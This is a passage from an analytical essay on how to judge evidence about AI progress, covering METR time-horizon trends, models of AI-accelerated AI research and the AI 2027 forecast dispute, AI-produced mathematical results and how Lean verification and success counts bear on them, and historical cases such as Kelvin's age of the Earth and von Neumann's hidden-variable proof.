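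METR published newer measurements in November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

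Companies have begun to publish results from their own research, which is closer to what most forecasts are about. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These rates put the 50% horizon at a few hours at most. Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes from OpenAI's data, after allowing for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes from Google's.

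Going from a horizon of 16 minutes to one of a working month takes 9.3 doublings, or 27, 40 or 60 months at METR's three rates. Naam puts the gap between the extrapolated benchmark horizon and OpenAI's at a factor of 33. Part of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert in that field might need only a tenth of the time. A factor of ten would still leave some of the gap unexplained.

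Naam also argues that the 80% horizon on real work is growing far more slowly than METR's trend. The gap is less clear at lower success rates. OpenAI's agents did better in October on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months.

### When AI speeds up AI research

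A constant doubling time leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up the research that improves it. Zenil and colleagues' formula for self-training can't say how fast such a loop would run, but economists have a standard equation for it. Let *A* be the level of AI software, roughly how much a developer can get out of a given amount of computing power, and let *R* be the research input. The growth rate of *A* is then

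*g* = *k* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

where *k* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and some steps have to wait for others. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows as *A* rises. If AI does all the research, so that *R* grows in proportion to *A*, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ − β). Growth then speeds up as *A* rises if λ is larger than β, and slows if λ is smaller.

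If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, each doubling of *A* takes 13% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many doublings take less than eight years in total. Nothing real can double infinitely many times, so the equation must stop applying at some point, but growth could be extremely fast before then. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.7, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and after a one-year first doubling, the tenth takes about three and a half years.

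Evidence about the exponents doesn't settle whether growth would slow or accelerate. A 2025 analysis by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden for the research organisation Forethought used values of λ ÷ β from about 0.4 to 3.6. Growth slows at the bottom of that range and accelerates for any value above 1.

Research also needs computing power for experiments. Suppose that *R* is *A*^0.6 × *C*^0.4, where *C* is the amount of compute. If *C* stays fixed, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(0.6λ − β). With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, the exponent drops from 0.2 to −0.08, so the values that produced an explosion now produce a slowdown. The severity of this bottleneck depends on how easily clever researchers, human or artificial, can make up for a lack of experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this in 2025 from data on four AI companies. The choice of equation reversed their answer,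 because researchers and compute substitute for each other well in one version of their model but not in another that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments.

The newest evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and reported in November 2026 that AI was accelerating the work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, since October 2025, an index of Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI, and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks.

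Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The 1.9 figure also depends on how one estimates the difficulty of the test questions. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that other assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR explicitly described its figure of about 80% for AI's share of the acceleration as a guess. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the speed-up.

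Even if METR is right, faster growth doesn't show that λ exceeds β. If AI assistance doubles *R*, and λ is 0.7, the growth rate immediately rises by a factor of 2^0.7, or about 1.6, whatever β is. The value of β affects only what happens afterwards, so we would expect to see a year of faster progress both at the start of an explosion and before a slowdown.

### The AI 2027 dispute

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. It came with a model that forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

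One of the model's two methods extended METR's 80% horizon from 15 minutes to the length a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, set that length at ten years of work, while another set it at a month and a half. The forecasters gave about equal weight to a curve with a constant doubling time of 4.5 months and one they called superexponential, in which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

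The physicist and blogger titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, worked out what this second curve implies. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, the horizon after *t* months is

*H*(*t*) = *H*(0) × (1 − α*t* ÷ *T*)^(ln 2 ÷ ln(1 − α))

The exponent is negative, so the horizon becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at *t* = *T* ÷ α. With the model's values, that is 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The formula *T* ÷ α doesn't include the starting horizon or the target. The research equation gives the same kind of curve when λ exceeds β by 0.15.

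The table shows how the curve affects the forecast date. It leaves out the model's other adjustments, such as the extra speed-up from AI assistance.

| Starting horizon | Horizon required | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 months | 45 months |

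A Reddit user tried the absurd starting value in the last row on the full simulation, and the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, though the median moved to 2035. Starting at 15 nanoseconds delays the date by more than 13 years with a constant doubling time, but by less than eight months on the other curve. If a forecast barely changes with how capable today's AI is, measurements of today's AI can't support it much.

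However, the curve is very sensitive to α. With a ten-year target, the date is 22 months away if each doubling is 20% shorter than the last, and 51 months away if each is 5% shorter. The original model fixed α at 10% in every run, and titotal could find no good reason for that value. He accepted that a formula that may eventually break down can still be a fair approximation for a few years, but he wanted evidence that this one was.

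The forecasters disagreed with most of the criticism but paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that many different curves fit the past data, but replied that the alternative to an imperfect model is "vibes". *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* reports that fixing one bug he found moved the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. With all corrections and improvements, including those from another critic, the median under Lifland's settings went from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

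They held their ground on the shape of the curve, and said they should have given the superexponential more weight. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition. If developers can reach that point with a finite amount of effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better software), the horizon has to grow faster than exponentially on the way there. This is a good argument that the curve steepens eventually, provided such an AI is possible. But it doesn't establish when the steepening starts or whether each doubling is 10% or 1% shorter than the last, and the forecast date depends on both.

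### How the forecasts have fared

The group has revised its forecasts often, in both directions. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would find harder to give up than all its human software engineers. Some of the change came from new measurements, but Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With his doubling time of four months, that judgement alone makes the forecast about six months earlier.

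By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) judged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that events were moving 70–90% as fast as predicted in AI 2027. Their median forecasts for the arrival of the automated coder ranged from November 2027 to January 2030.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed their minds within three months because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they estimated from it that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which would put the acceleration five months ahead of the original scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given this a probability below 4%. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. A company would rather have such an AI working alone than the best human researchers working without AI. Lifland's median for this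 had been around 2030.

It is too early to score the predicted dates, and one can't simply compare the medians because the milestones have changed. The intermediate predictions have a mixed record. AI 2027 predicted that AI would substantially speed up AI research, and if METR is right, this has happened ahead of schedule. But Naam finds that the scenario overestimated the length of task AI can do in real research by a factor of more than 100. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer thezvi agrees with the direction of the latest revision but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are now overreacting.

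### Vary the equations as well as the numbers

Each run of the AI 2027 model drew new values for most inputs, and the results formed a wide spread of dates. But a spread like this covers only the uncertainty that the modellers put in. Since α was the same in every run, you couldn't tell from the spread how much the dates depended on it.

In robustness analysis, a modeller changes the structure of the model and checks which conclusions stay the same. The biologist Richard Levins recommended this in 1966 for models of populations, all of which leave out a great deal. If several models leave out different things and still give the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one omission.

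METR's trend passes some tests of this kind. METR fitted an exponential, a straight line and a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a finite time) to data on models released between 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. METR sees no sign of a slowdown that would suggest an S-shaped curve, but notes that one can't use the early part of such a curve to estimate where it levels off.

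*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the human completion times, which METR treats as known exactly. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or between three and a half and eight months of growth. The growth rate on these tasks is therefore more reliable than any particular horizon. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

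The usual objection to robustness analysis is that agreement between models means little if they share an assumption. The philosophers Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober made this objection to Levins in 1993. Ten models that all assume constant growth will all predict constant growth, so running them doesn't test whether growth is constant.

The AI Futures Project ran into this problem in 2026. Its August update had three ways to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need, based on time horizons, revenue, and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The uplift method is simple enough to check by hand. Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2 and the uplift needed for an automated coder at 20, and assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving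 a forecast of May 2028.

The forecast date also depends on the starting value. Kokotajlo took 1.04 from a METR study as roughly a lower bound, while a survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. Changing the value from 1.04 to 4 moves the date from spring 2030 to autumn 2027.

The three methods differed only in how they set the target. The rest of the model, including how AI assistance feeds back into research, was the same each time. The forecasters were surprised that all three methods gave similar dates and took this as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. METR's report then implied an acceleration that had a very low probability in the model, a mismatch that could not be seen from the agreement in dates.

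The November update uses more varied methods. It extrapolates research judgement, self-reported productivity and the share of research tasks that AI does at Anthropic, among other things, and the resulting dates run from February 2027 to mid-2028. The equations differ, but several of the methods rely on Anthropic's data or on METR's interpretation of it, and the simple methods assume that a recent trend will continue. If the redacted evidence had another explanation, or if staff overestimated how much AI helps them, many of the dates would change together.

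Results from other companies are a more independent check. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run but 25% of those that involve writing code for the systems that serve its models. A superhuman AI researcher would have to be good at both, and at choosing what to work on. If one is coming in 2027, the 25% figure should rise steeply in the next few months, and the increase would appear in OpenAI's next report.

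## Judge what an AI system's mathematical results show about its abilities

In 2026 AI systems began to settle well-known open problems in mathematics, and many people took this as evidence of how capable AI is in general. Such an argument uses a formal result, either a proof or a test score, to support a broader conclusion about the system's abilities, and the evidence required depends on that conclusion. One verified success refutes the claim that no AI could do such a thing. A claim about how often AI succeeds needs a count of all the attempts and their cost, and a claim about other fields needs evidence from those fields.

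### What a single success can refute

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misinterpretation". "Open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. The OpenAI researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of their posts.

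So the bridge premise, that nobody had solved the problems marked "open", was false. GPT-5 had shown that it could search the literature well, which is useful but doesn't show that AI can solve open problems.

Better evidence came on 20 May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Erdős thought that the maximum number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart, among *n* points on a plane, grows only slightly faster than *n*. Bloom had criticised the use of his list to measure AI progress, since many of the problems that AI had solved were obscure and could be solved with small changes to known techniques. But in *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) call the solutions to this problem and two other famous ones a "watershed moment". Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* treats such results as an existence proof that AI can make highly significant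 contributions to mathematics.

A success refutes only the claims that rule it out. This one doesn't contradict the Ingenia theorem, which is about learning human behaviour from samples. It also doesn't refute the claim that AI only recombines existing ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions to open problems often do that, and that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one.

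### What a Lean proof certifies

Language models can write convincing proofs that are wrong. Early in 2026, a group of mathematicians gave AI systems ten unpublished research problems in a project called First Proof. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the systems confidently produced proofs for all ten, but experts judged only two correct.

Many AI companies now publish proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author writes both the statement and the proof in Lean, and a program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and definitions. If the kernel accepts the proof, readers don't have to trust whoever wrote it. Cook (2026) points out in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that writing such proofs used to be extremely tedious. It can still take a lot of work. The disproof of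 the unit distance conjecture was 18 pages long, but the Lean version had 1.2 million lines, mainly because the disproof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet added to Lean's library.

One way to cheat is to assume the result as an axiom. Another is to redefine a term in the statement so that the statement becomes trivial. The research organisation Epoch AI guards against both with a program called Comparator. Comparator accepts a proof only if the statement and its definitions exactly match a trusted copy and the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three.

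But the trusted copy may not match what mathematicians meant. Suppose someone writes Goldbach's conjecture as "every even number is the sum of two primes" and forgets to add "above 2". An AI system could disprove this with the number 2, because the smallest sum of two primes is 4. Lean would correctly accept the disproof, but Goldbach's conjecture would still be open.

An AI agent disproved the statement in Erdős problem 741 under one definition of "density" and proved it under another. The problem is still open under a third. Both proofs are valid, so someone has to decide which definition Erdős's question calls for.

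Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new or important. It would have accepted correct Lean versions of the old solutions that GPT-5 found in 2025. One of OpenAI's more recent results is a method for multiplying *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers in about *n*²·²⁵ steps. According to a summary quoted in *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), nobody has yet found a case where the method is faster in practice.

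### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is, roughly, to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that a singularity can form. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on the proof for 88 hours, and producing and checking a Lean version took another 17 hours.

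The exact statement matters here too. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) explains that Clay poses the problem in four versions, and that OpenAI claims to have proved the two that amount to a disproof. These versions allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, and in OpenAI's proof this force drives a fluid that starts at rest towards a singularity. This answers the official question but leaves open whether a fluid can develop a singularity without an outside force. The proof also doesn't imply that water could reach infinite speed, because the equations treat a fluid as continuous, whereas water consists of molecules.

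Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that the proof's Lean code compiled as expected and that there seems to be a consensus that the result is correct. But Gregory Eyink of Johns Hopkins University said in Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the 166-page paper "on the human side". The Clay Institute describes the problem as "apparently" solved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers awarding a prize. OpenAI has said it won't claim the money.

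It is less clear how much of the achievement belongs to the AI system. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, using AI tools that included OpenAI's. OpenAI began its own attempt after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. Buckmaster believes that OpenAI knew about the pair's approach. OpenAI says its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before it was released, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of OpenAI products helped to improve its models. The dispute affects how well the proof supports the claim that AI can find such an approach unaided, but not whether the theorem is true.

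### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. A day later it withdrew three because a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others. According to thezvi, none of the withdrawn papers had a Lean proof.

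By late November, about 42% of the main results had been checked in the proof assistant Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Specialists have only begun to examine the rest. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area, number theory, and only seven seemed relevant to him. Only one had been checked in Lean.

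Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that OpenAI's new advisory group of mathematicians said its participation was not a validation of OpenAI's mathematical results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* is therefore wrong to describe the results as confirmed by the group.

Mathematicians draw very different conclusions from the release. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alex Kontorovich wrote that a human who proved this would win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the papers as AI slop that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them. Both could be right, since a badly written paper can contain an important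 theorem. Timothy Gowers had already judged that AI went from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher within the year, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*. His comparison describes AI's best work, so it doesn't show how reliably AI produces work of that quality.

Three weeks later OpenAI claimed to have refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which is that the time needed to solve a basic form of the satisfiability problem grows exponentially with the number of variables. Computer scientists have assumed this hypothesis in hundreds of papers to show that other problems can't be solved quickly. If OpenAI is right, the proofs in those papers are still valid, but they no longer establish their conclusions because they rely on a false assumption. P ≠ NP is a weaker conjecture and could still be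 true, since the claimed algorithm is faster than exponential but doesn't run in polynomial time.

OpenAI has used Lean to check its AI's claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis, are examining the result with Ryan Williams of MIT. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports their warning that their involvement does not certify the result.

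### Counting the failures

In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported that the tokens needed to find its solutions cost roughly $2,000. The software developer Willison (2026) noted on his blog that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent money on without success. Adamczewski and Bloom call announcements like this "a numerator without a denominator", meaning that they report the successes without the number of attempts.

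Epoch AI's test, FrontierMath Erdős, shows how many conjectures AI models attempted as well as how many they solved. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult, all of them open in August 2026. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, and the other four models solved none.

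Epoch then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, the model solved five of the conjectures at least once.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

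Epoch spent more than $220,000 on all the attempts, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. The costs of the cheapest successful attempt at each one add up to $1,586. A company that reported only those attempts could truthfully say that its model had solved five important problems for about $320 each.

At these budgets, GPT-6 Astra seems to solve a few of the problems reliably and most of them hardly ever, so the 3% score is also not its chance of solving any given problem. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts, which would happen less than once in a billion times if its chance on each attempt were 3%. Epoch made another 172 attempts on 56 of the unsolved conjectures, and all of them failed.

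Even the count of two depends on the budget. GPT-6 Astra disproved problem 1 during the main run, but this cost $405, so Epoch didn't count it. A $500 limit would have raised the count to three. The Lean requirement may also exclude some successes, because a model can find a correct argument but reach the spending limit before formalising it.

The list has since become a useful check on newer systems. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them in OpenAI's October release. OpenAI couldn't have picked the problems to suit its successes, because Bloom chose them before anyone knew which ones AI would solve. But OpenAI hasn't published the computing time for each problem, so we can't compare 17 out of 68 directly with GPT-6 Astra's 3%.

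A success rate is harder to get from the October release as a whole. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives about 9%, but some of the families contain only partial solutions, and we don't know how hard the other problems were. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures too. Some of the questions are so specific that several mathematicians suspect the model came up with them itself, which could have let it favour questions it was able to answer.

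### A score describes the whole set-up

The number of attempts also affects ordinary test scores. FrontierMath Tier 4 is an Epoch AI test of very hard math problems with known answers. In 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs, but not the same six. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a score of 13% for either run alone and 17% when counting every problem solved in at least one run.

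The software around a model, called a harness, can matter much more. The harness determines what the model sees, which tools it can use and what it keeps from earlier steps. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out how unfamiliar, game-like environments behave. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context.

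The standard score is better for comparing models, because it isn't tailored to any one company's product. The higher score may better indicate what someone could achieve with OpenAI's tools. But neither score measures the model alone, and someone who reads only the lower one might mistake a limit of the harness for a limit of the model.

### From mathematics to other research

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of FrontierMath Tier 4, and Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish the best systems from one another. The same month, Epoch reported that the model scored 3% on the Erdős problems. The two tests differ in several ways, including the Lean requirement, but the gap shows that a near-perfect score on one test can be a poor predictor of success on another, even within mathematics.

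Research in other fields can differ even more. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. This is evidence that technical skill isn't enough for good research. But two papers are a small sample, and the study came before GPT-6 Astra, so we can't conclude that Astra, which saturated Tier 4, would fail the same way.

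According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on an index that combines many tests, and it set a record on the index's mathematics version. But it trails Fable by 164 to 167 on the software engineering version. So the best model at mathematics isn't the best at everything, although it is close behind in software engineering.

Mathematical ability plausibly predicts wider research ability. To write a long proof, a system must choose a strategy, notice when it has failed and avoid mistakes over many steps, and scientists must do the same. In 2025, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that advancing general reasoning was the most promising way to get AI to solve hard mathematical problems, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better* reports. If the recent gains in mathematics came from better general reasoning, we should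 expect gains elsewhere too. Better mathematics could also speed up work in the many fields that use it directly, such as engineering and medicine.

The main reason for doubt is that mathematics is unusually easy to verify. Once someone has written a problem correctly in Lean, a company can run thousands of attempts and keep any that the kernel accepts. It can also use the kernel's results to train the next model. A biologist with a thousand proposed drugs has no such program and may need years of experiments to find out which work. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents also had no program that could check whether their results would satisfy the papers' authors.

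Ease of checking is only part of the explanation, because programmers can also test code automatically, yet GPT-6 Astra still trails on software engineering. But it is a reason to expect faster progress on problems that are already stated precisely and whose solutions are easy to check than on the rest of research.

Mathematicians also have to find questions worth answering, and FrontierMath Erdős doesn't test this. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering the statements of crucial lemmas (intermediate results) is often much harder than proving them. To test whether AI can find good questions, researchers could give a system a field of mathematics instead of a list of problems, then ask specialists to judge its questions alongside human ones without telling them which came from AI.

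## Compare with cases from other sciences whose outcome is known

Most of the disputes discussed so far are still open, so we can't check who judged the bridge premises correctly. Older sciences have settled many similar disputes, in which someone extended a formal result to a claim about the world. Later work showed whether the claim was right and which premise decided it.

### Kelvin's age of the Earth

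Rock gets warmer with depth, which means that the Earth is losing heat through its surface. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, in *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth*, used this fact to estimate when the surface had solidified. (He later became Lord Kelvin, and most accounts use that name.)

He treated the early Earth as a solid body at one high temperature whose surface suddenly cooled and stayed cool. Heat then escapes by conduction, passing from each piece of rock to the next. The outer layer cools first, and as it thickens, the temperature rises more gradually with depth. Joseph Fourier's theory of heat makes this exact. Let *T* be the initial temperature above that of the surface, *G* the present rise in temperature per foot of depth, and κ a measure of how quickly heat spreads through rock. The time since cooling began is then

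*t* = *T*² ÷ (πκ*G*²)

Kelvin took *T* as 7,000°F, *G* as 1/50°F per foot and κ as 400 square feet a year. The formula gives 49,000,000 × 2,500 ÷ (3.1416 × 400), or 97.5 million years, close to Kelvin's own figure of 98 million. The table also uses his higher estimate of rock's melting temperature and the lowest and highest gradients he quoted.

| Initial temperature | Depth for each extra 1°F | Age |
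|---|---|---|
| 7,000°F | 50 feet | 98 million years |
| 10,000°F | 50 feet | 199 million years |
| 7,000°F | 110 feet | 472 million years |
| 7,000°F | 15 feet | 9 million years |

Kelvin concluded that the Earth's surface had probably solidified between 20 million and 400 million years ago, and that geologists could not assume unlimited time. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Better inputs would not have corrected this error. According to American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007), the same calculation with modern values gives 24 million to 96 million years. For the formula to give 4.5 billion years, the temperature would have to rise by only 1°F per 340 feet of depth, or the young Earth would have to have been about 47,500°F.

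Kelvin wrongly assumed that heat moves through the whole Earth by conduction. In 100 million years, conduction can remove heat only from roughly the outer 100 kilometres, so the deep interior contributes nothing to the gradient at the surface. John Perry, his former assistant, pointed out in 1895 that if the interior can flow, convection keeps carrying heat to the underside of a thin solid lid, and the gradient stays high for much longer.

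A simplified version of Perry's calculation shows how much longer. It assumes that a well-mixed fluid of radius *R* lies under a solid lid of thickness *L*, and that both store heat equally well. The fluid cools from *T*₀ to *T*₁ in about (*RL* ÷ 3κ) × ln(*T*₀ ÷ *T*₁). With a 50-kilometre lid, today's gradient of about 36°C per kilometre implies the fluid is 1,800°C hotter than the surface. Cooling to that point from Kelvin's 7,000°F, or 3,900°C, takes about 2.2 billion years. American Scientist reports that Perry's model allowed any age up to two or three billion years.

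Adding radioactivity to Kelvin's calculation hardly changes his estimate of the Earth's age, although many accounts blame his error on his ignorance of it. Radioactivity releases heat throughout the mantle, which is 2,900 kilometres thick, and by conduction alone only the heat released near the surface could have escaped by now.

Kelvin gave arguments for his premise that the Earth is solid. *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* cites experiments in which molten granite shrank by about 20% as it froze. A solid crust would therefore have been denser than the liquid below it, and Kelvin argued that it would have broken up and sunk until the whole globe was nearly solid. He had also worked out that the Earth as a whole is more rigid than glass. Perry replied that rock could be rigid over short periods and still flow over a billion years. Kelvin should have been receptive to this, because he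 liked to demonstrate that bullets sink through shoemaker's wax, which seems solid, within a year. However, his reply in Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth* deals with another of Perry's suggestions, that rock conducts heat better when it is hot.

Kelvin also had what looked like independent confirmation. He had calculated that the Sun could have shone at its present rate for no more than 100 million years, which agreed well with his age for the Earth. His estimate for the Sun was also wrong, but for a different reason, since nobody knew about nuclear fusion. The agreement gave him confidence in both numbers, but neither calculation tested whether the Earth's interior can flow or whether the Sun has another source of energy.

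### Von Neumann and hidden variables

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. A hidden-variable theory adds further facts about each particle, which settle every result in advance. In 1932 John von Neumann proved that no such theory can reproduce the quantum probabilities if it satisfies four assumptions. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, set them out:

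- Every physical quantity has an average value in any large collection of systems.
- The average of a sum of quantities equals the sum of their averages, even if nobody can measure the quantities together.
- Each quantity corresponds to one mathematical operator, and a function of the quantity corresponds to the same function of the operator.
- A sum of quantities corresponds to the sum of their operators.

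Von Neumann inferred from his proof that quantum mechanics would have to be "objectively false" for a non-statistical description of the same processes to be possible. In 1952, David Bohm published a hidden-variable theory that makes the same predictions as quantum mechanics. Yet in 1963 the physicists Josef Jauch and Constantin Piron still regarded von Neumann's proof as a "rather decisive answer" (Dardashti 2021, *No-Go Theorems*).

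The assumption about averages turned out to be the weak one. In suitable units, measuring an electron's spin in direction *x* or direction *y* gives either +1 or −1. Measuring their sum requires a separate experiment, along the diagonal between the two directions, which gives +√2 or −√2. Suppose that hidden facts settle all three results for each electron. The *x* and *y* values add up to −2, 0 or 2, never to ±√2, so the rule fails for every electron. But if each of the three results is positive for half of the electrons and negative for the other half, all three averages are zero, and the rule holds for the collection.

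Quantum mechanics requires the rule only for whole collections, but von Neumann also applied it to the smaller groups that the hidden variables would pick out. Grete Hermann objected in 1935 that he had given no reason for this step and that it assumed what he was trying to prove. Few people noticed her objection, and John Bell made it again independently in 1966. He later called the proof "not merely false but *foolish*".

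Bub, in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof* (2010), defends von Neumann by arguing that the rule about averages defines what a "sum" means for quantities that nobody can measure together, so it can't be a false assumption. On this reading, the theorem rules out only theories in which measurements reveal values that the usual quantum quantities already had, and Bohm's theory isn't one of them. In one of Bohm's examples, a particle in a box is at rest until someone measures its momentum, and the measurement sets it moving. Dieks, in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (2018), also holds that von Neumann never claimed to exclude every kind of hidden variable.

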